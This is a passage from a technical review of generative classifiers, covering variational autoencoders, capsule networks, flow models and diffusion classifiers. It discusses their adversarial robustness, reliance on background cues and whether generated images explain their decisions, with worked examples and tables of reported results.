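where p(y) measures how common the class is. If all classes are equally common, the model returns the label under which the image is most probable. GANs cannot classify in this way without further work, because they produce images but give no probability for an existing one. Researchers call ordinary classifiers "discriminative", since they learn only the probability of each label given the image.

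Here the distribution that supplies the pictures also supplies the labels, which sounds ideal for the visual test. But the probability of an image depends on all of its pixels, and most of them may be background. Suppose a photograph 32 pixels square shows an airplane flying low over the sea. The airplane covers 200 pixels and the water covers the other 824. For simplicity, treat the pixels as independent. On the log scale, each airplane pixel favours "airplane" over "ship" by 0.05, and each water pixel favours "ship" by 0.02:

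log p(x | airplane) − log p(x | ship) = 200 × 0.05 − 824 × 0.02 = 10 − 16.48 = −6.48

If the classes are equally common, the odds are about 650 to 1 in favour of "ship". An airplane pixel is stronger evidence than a water pixel, but there are four times as many water pixels. The same model might draw excellent airplanes, usually against a blue sky, and someone looking at those pictures could not tell that the background can decide the label.

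### Digits

MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so this problem hardly arises. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. Each one has an encoder and a decoder, which do much the same jobs as ContraNet's encoder and generator. To classify an image x, their model looks for the code z from which each decoder can best redraw it. Leaving out a constant, the score for class c is

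ℓ_c(x) = max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − KL(z) ]

G_c(z) is the picture that the decoder for class c draws from code z, σ² sets how much a difference in pixels counts, and KL(z) penalises unusual codes. The search tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The digit with the highest score becomes the label. Schott and colleagues call this "analysis by synthesis".

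In this model, the drawn picture is part of the score. If the model labels a smudge "7", we can compare the smudge with the best 7 and the best 1 that the model found.

The model was 99.0% accurate on ordinary test digits, against 99.1% for a standard convolutional network. Schott and colleagues then attacked it with many methods and recorded the smallest change to each image that altered the label. The median length of this change was 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the standard network and 1.4 for an adversarially trained one. When they counted altered pixels, the medians were 22 for the model, 9 for the standard network and 4 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network did better than the model when they measured the largest change to any single pixel (0.34 against 0.23). Schott and colleagues concede that the search over codes prevents attackers from computing gradients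 in the usual way, which may make the model seem more robust than it is.

The altered images that fooled the model tended to look like something between the old digit and the new one, so its errors make some sense to people. The changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were also easy to see, but seemed to have little to do with the new digit. Schott and colleagues judged the images by eye. Golan and colleagues provide better evidence. In their study of controversial images, this was the generative model that best predicted people's ratings.

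Golan and colleagues also checked whether the advantage came from having a separate network for each digit. They trained ten ordinary networks, one per digit, and these matched people's answers no better than a single ordinary network did. Generative training therefore seems to matter, but the model can be simple. The second-best model on the digits was a kernel density estimate, which scores an image by its pixel distance to the stored training images of each class. This method is close to a lookup table, and it came last on CIFAR-10.

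Rezaeifar, Taran and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Classification by Re-generation*, explicitly ask whether deep networks come to understand objects or merely map inputs to labels. They cite an experiment in which networks trained on normal images did much worse on negatives, which people recognise easily. Their alternative classifier also uses one variational autoencoder per class. Each autoencoder redraws the image 300 times, and the class whose versions are closest to the original becomes the label.

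This method labelled 98.27% of MNIST digits correctly, and 89% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. It can also reject an image when the model redraws it about equally well using either of the two best class labels. At one setting, accuracy on the remaining digits rose to 99.73%, but the method also rejected 4.8% of the test digits even though it had labelled them correctly. At the same setting, a model trained on digits rejected 92.65% of clothing images.

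These are respectable results for a simple method, but they don't settle the question that Rezaeifar and colleagues started from. They point out that the filters in each decoder resemble parts of its digit, while those of an autoencoder trained on all the digits don't. This is hardly surprising, since each decoder was trained on only one digit. They also didn't test their own method on negative images. A decoder trained on white digits against black would probably struggle to redraw a black digit against white.

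### Class-conditional capsules

A capsule network draws images from the same numbers it uses to classify them. A capsule is a group of units that together output a vector, and the last layer has one capsule for each class. The vector's length measures how strongly the network detects the class, and its direction describes the particular instance, such as its pose. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, trained such a network to redraw its input from the capsule of the correct class. When an adversarial image produced the wrong label, the redrawn picture was usually much further from the input than for an ordinary image, so they could detect the attack.

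The idea is close to ContraNet's, but here the picture depends on much more information from the classifier than its label. The longest vector still determines the label before the network draws the picture, whereas in analysis by synthesis the quality of the picture determines the label.

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) compared a capsule network with two convolutional networks of equal size. One convolutional network reconstructed the input from a group of units assigned to the predicted class, and the other from all the units in the same layer. They designed an attack that alters an image to get a chosen wrong label while keeping the reconstruction close to the input. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen label and escaped detection.

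| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 33.7 | 29.8 | 79.2 |
| Convolutional, units for the predicted class | 68.1 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Convolutional, all units | 71.2 | 88.4 | 99.3 |

Even the capsule network missed most attacks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network succeeded much more often between classes that look alike, which was not true of the convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that capsule networks rely on features closer to those people use.

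One of their own results is evidence against this. When they inverted the brightness of MNIST digits, the capsule network mislabelled 91.0% of them, more than either convolutional network. It did flag every mislabelled digit as suspicious, because it could not redraw them. A person can read a black seven on white as easily as a white one on black, but the network seems to have learned the shape of a seven only together with its usual colours.

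In a second paper, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst and colleagues added a loss that rewards redrawn pictures when the network gives them the predicted label. They also asked people to label the altered images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one SVHN image at a time and chose a digit from 0 to 9, without knowing the purpose of the study. Five people labelled each of the 1,500 images.

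The important images came from successful attacks in which the attacker knew the network's design but not its weights. When such attacks also escaped the capsule network's detectors, people gave 69.7% of the images the attacker's target label. The figure for an ordinary convolutional network was 14.3%. Both figures count images on which the five people agreed. An image altered until the capsule network classified it as an 8 therefore often looked like an 8 to people too. Yang and colleagues reported the same effect for ContraNet, but from a few examples that they judged themselves.

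It is unclear how much this result shows about the classifier. The 69.7% covers only attacks that produced the target label and passed the detectors, and at most 37.0% of the attacks of this kind produced the target label. An image has to resemble the picture drawn for its label to pass the detectors, so the detectors may account for much of the resemblance to an 8. The viewers also could not answer "none of these".

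On CIFAR-10 the effect was even weaker. Qin and colleagues show one successful case per class, but acknowledge that the altered images do not reliably resemble the target class. In the earlier paper they had also doubted whether the approach suits ImageNet, where the object is only part of the scene, and wrote that redrawing a whole photograph from a code for one class "seems misguided".

### Why a good generator can be a poor classifier

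Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why success on digits may not carry over to photographs. Their argument starts from the loss for an image x and its label y:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label from the image. With ten equally common classes, the second term is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for a model that ignores the label. Their model needed 3.47 bits for each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph. A photograph has 3,072 values, so the first term is roughly 10,700 bits, and the second is about 0.03% of the total. Training can therefore reduce the total far more by slightly improving predictions of grass and fur than by learning to tell a cat from a dog.

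They tested this with a flow model, which turns an image into a code through reversible steps, so it can calculate the image's probability exactly. Used as a classifier, the basic version labelled 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Schott and colleagues had reached 54% on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary attempt with analysis by synthesis. Adding a classification loss raised the flow model's CIFAR-10 figure to 83.2%, and a design that reserves part of the code for the class reached 84.0%.

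With the additional loss, the model needed more bits to describe the photographs, at 3.54 per value. The increase was about 215 bits per photograph, some 65 times the most information the label can provide. By the measure used to train such generators, the model without the additional loss was therefore better, even though it was a much worse classifier.

Even the improved models were fragile. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes, moving gradually from one to the other:

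x_α = α·x₁ + (1 − α)·x₀

A model that has learned what the classes look like should assign low probability to blends of two images from different classes. On MNIST it did, and the blends stayed above the detection threshold all the way from one image to the other in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, they stayed above it in all 1,179 pairs. The CIFAR-10 blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs, about a fifth of which fell below the same threshold. An attack that moves between images of different classes in a similar way always succeeded undetected on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

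To find out why, they pasted MNIST digits onto greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits stayed as easy to tell apart as before, but the backgrounds made the images much harder to predict. The model still classified 98% of them correctly and generated recognisable digits, but it treated blends as probable, just as it had on CIFAR-10. The cause appears to be the amount of detail unrelated to the class. So a model can draw a class recognisably and label ordinary images well, and still give confident answers for images that belong to no class.

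This also matters for detecting mismatched labels. A model can be almost certain of the right label when its log-probability is only 10 or 20 higher than any other label's. The log-probabilities of different photographs vary by far more than that, so an image paired with the wrong label does not stand out. Fetaya and colleagues found that the probabilities for the correct label and for the most likely wrong one largely overlapped.

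They also proved that a nearly perfect generative model can still be open to attack. Their example uses the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 fills only about one part in 10¹²⁷ of a ball of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Suppose that one in a million images of class A lies in the inner ball and the rest lie in the shell around it. A model that spreads class A evenly over the whole outer ball will be right about almost every image, but will give class A practically no probability in the inner ball. If one in a billion images of class B also lies there, the model will label the entire inner ball B, although class A is a thousand times more common in it. An attacker can move any class A image from the shell into the inner ball by changing it by a distance of at most 0.1. The example is artificial and rules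 out only a general guarantee of robustness, but it shows that a very small error in the distribution can put half of all images within reach of an attack.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

The generators of 2019 were weak by current standards, and the strongest recent case for classification by generation uses diffusion models. Their error in estimating noise can stand in for the probability of the image. To classify a photograph x, one adds random noise ε to obtain x_t, asks the model to estimate the noise under each label y, and averages the error over many noise samples and noise levels t:

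log p(x | y) ≈ −E[ ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖² ]

The predicted class is the label with the smallest average error. The model uses the same estimate, ε_θ(x_t, y), at each step when it draws an image of class y.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers rely less on spurious cues. Waterbirds asks for waterbirds to be told from land birds, and most of its waterbirds appear in front of water. A classifier that uses the background will do well on average but fail on waterbirds on land. CelebA is used to test recognition of blond hair, and few of its blond people are men. Camelyon contains tissue slides, with test slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. FMoW consists of satellite images from different regions and years. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Familiar" means test images like the training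 data. "Shifted" means the group with the lowest accuracy in Waterbirds and CelebA, the new hospital in Camelyon, and changes in both region and year in FMoW.

| Dataset | Standard classifier, familiar | Standard classifier, shifted | Best discriminative method, shifted | Diffusion classifier, familiar | Diffusion classifier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
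| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |

The large improvement on Waterbirds is evidence that the model uses the bird as well as the background. But accuracy still falls by 17 percentage points in the worst group, so the background still influences the label. On CelebA, the diffusion classifier barely beat the best of the discriminative methods, some of which were designed to counter misleading cues.

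Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so the diffusion models had no advantage from extra data. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest discriminative network, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. In a test on written comments, where both kinds of classifier had the same architecture, training on p(x | y) raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered accuracy on familiar comments from 91.4% to 79.8%.

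Their explanation is that a discriminative classifier stops learning too early. Once it can identify most waterbirds by the water in the background, its loss on those photographs is nearly zero, so further training teaches it little about beaks and feet. A generative model has to predict the whole photograph, so it keeps learning about the bird.

Fetaya and colleagues see the need to predict everything as a weakness, while Li and colleagues see it as a strength. Their findings are compatible, partly because Fetaya and colleagues tested resistance to deliberate attacks and blended images, while Li and colleagues tested accuracy on images such as waterbirds photographed on land. The models also differ. A diffusion model's error is a reweighted version of the bound on its log-probability, which may reduce the influence of fine detail unrelated to the class.

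Li and colleagues also used a toy problem to find out which features a generative classifier prefers. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus random variation with standard deviation σ, and a spurious feature equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. (They also vary the size of the spurious feature and add over a thousand features of pure noise.) Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights independent features by the difference between their class means divided by their variance within a class. With unlimited data and σ = 0.15, the two weights are

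core: 2 / 0.15² ≈ 88.9  spurious: 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4

so the core feature counts twenty times as much. With σ = 0.6, the core weight drops to about 5.6 and the spurious feature matters almost as much. In their experiments with limited data, the generative classifier did better than logistic regression on the minority group in the first case, but worse overall in the second.

A generative classifier therefore relies more on features that vary little within a class, whether or not people consider them part of it. In Waterbirds, the bird is more consistent than the background because some waterbirds appear on land. If every airplane in a dataset had the same blue sky behind it and the airplanes varied a great deal, the classifier would rely more on the sky.

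Diffusion classifiers are also very slow, since the model has to process many noisy copies of the photograph for every class. Researchers are still studying how these classifiers combine the resulting errors. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) examines whether models that can generate complex scenes can also recognise them, and considers the choice of noise levels as one factor. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) traces biases in the error score to individual pixels and noise levels, and describes the classifiers' decision process as still largely unexplored.

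### Canonical latent representations

If diffusion models learn the background together with the object, a way to separate the two would help. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that does not require anyone to mark the object. Like DiffGuard, the method first inverts a real photograph into a noisy latent code x, using the photograph's own label. It then looks for the directions in which a small change to x most affects the model's internal features. In one photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, moving x along such directions changed the angler in the background and left the fish nearly intact.

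Because the label stays fixed throughout, Xu and colleagues reason that these large changes must concern something other than the class. They therefore remove the directions v₁ to v_k from the code:

x̃ = x − Σ_j (v_j · x) v_j

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the code (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The diffusion model then turns x̃ back into an image, called a canonical sample. The number of directions removed depends on the photograph, and the method stops when removing more of them would have much less effect.

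A weakness of this reasoning is that a class can vary in ways that belong to it, as birds do when they fly, perch or swim. Changing a bird's pose may change the features a lot without changing the bird's class, so the method could remove the pose along with the background. A canonical sample would then show a typical bird rather than everything the model has learned about birds.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem, where they generated points along a short line segment and scattered them with noise unrelated to the class. The method moved most of the points back onto a line, whereas classifier-free guidance mainly pushed them away from the other class. In another test, they grouped 1,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes by the diffusion model's features. The groups matched the true classes better after they removed the unwanted directions.

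In the most informative test, the researchers trained another classifier, a ResNet-50, on the full set of ImageNet photographs, with help from the canonical samples and their features. There were only a tenth as many canonical samples as photographs. The researchers then tested the classifier on photographs with the background shuffled or removed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Help from the diffusion model | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds | Object only |
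|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 81.1 | 87.6 |
| Features of ordinary photographs | 96.3 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| Samples made with guidance | 96.3 | 82.6 | 87.8 |
| Canonical samples | 96.3 | 83.6 | 88.5 |

Features of ordinary photographs made the classifier worse at recognising an object without its background, which suggests that the diffusion model's features mix object and background. Canonical samples helped, but guided samples produced more than half of the same improvement on shuffled backgrounds. Canonical samples outperformed guided samples by one percentage point on shuffled backgrounds and by 0.7 points on objects alone. The method sometimes produces images with visible flaws, and it requires a lot of computation.

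These results are evidence that the canonical samples contain useful information about the class. Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of a different network, so their results do not indicate how the diffusion model itself would label a photograph.

### When a picture is evidence about a decision

When a model both generates images and classifies them, its images are evidence about its decisions only to the extent that the same quantities determine both. The overlap is partial even when the model classifies using Bayes' rule. An image depends on p(x | y) for one label, but the decision depends on how p(x | y) differs between labels, so whatever two classes have in common cancels out.

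Suppose a model's log-probability for a photograph of a stop sign splits neatly into colour and shape. Under "STOP", colour contributes −100 and shape −40. Under "No Entry", also a red sign, they contribute −101 and −55. The difference is

(−100 + 101) + (−40 + 55) = 1 + 15 = 16

in favour of "STOP", nearly all of it from the shape. Under "Ahead only", which is blue, colour might contribute −160, and it would then account for most of the difference. The model would draw the same red octagon for "STOP" in both cases. The picture shows that the model represents the colour and the shape, but how much each one matters depends on the alternative.

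In analysis by synthesis, researchers can see what a decision is based on by comparing the best picture for each class with the input. In a capsule network, the picture depends on the whole vector but the label depends only on the vector's length, so a detail in the picture may have had no effect on the label. A diffusion model estimates noise both to draw and to classify, but on different inputs. It draws by working on its own unfinished images, often with guidance that exaggerates the label, and classifies by working on noisy copies of a real photograph, usually without guidance.

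For a diffusion classifier, the difference in error between two labels is a sum over pixels (or over positions in a compressed version of the image). For a photograph of a bird on water, researchers can therefore calculate how much of the difference comes from the bird and how much from the background. If most of it comes from the water, the model has labelled the photograph by its background, even if it draws birds well.
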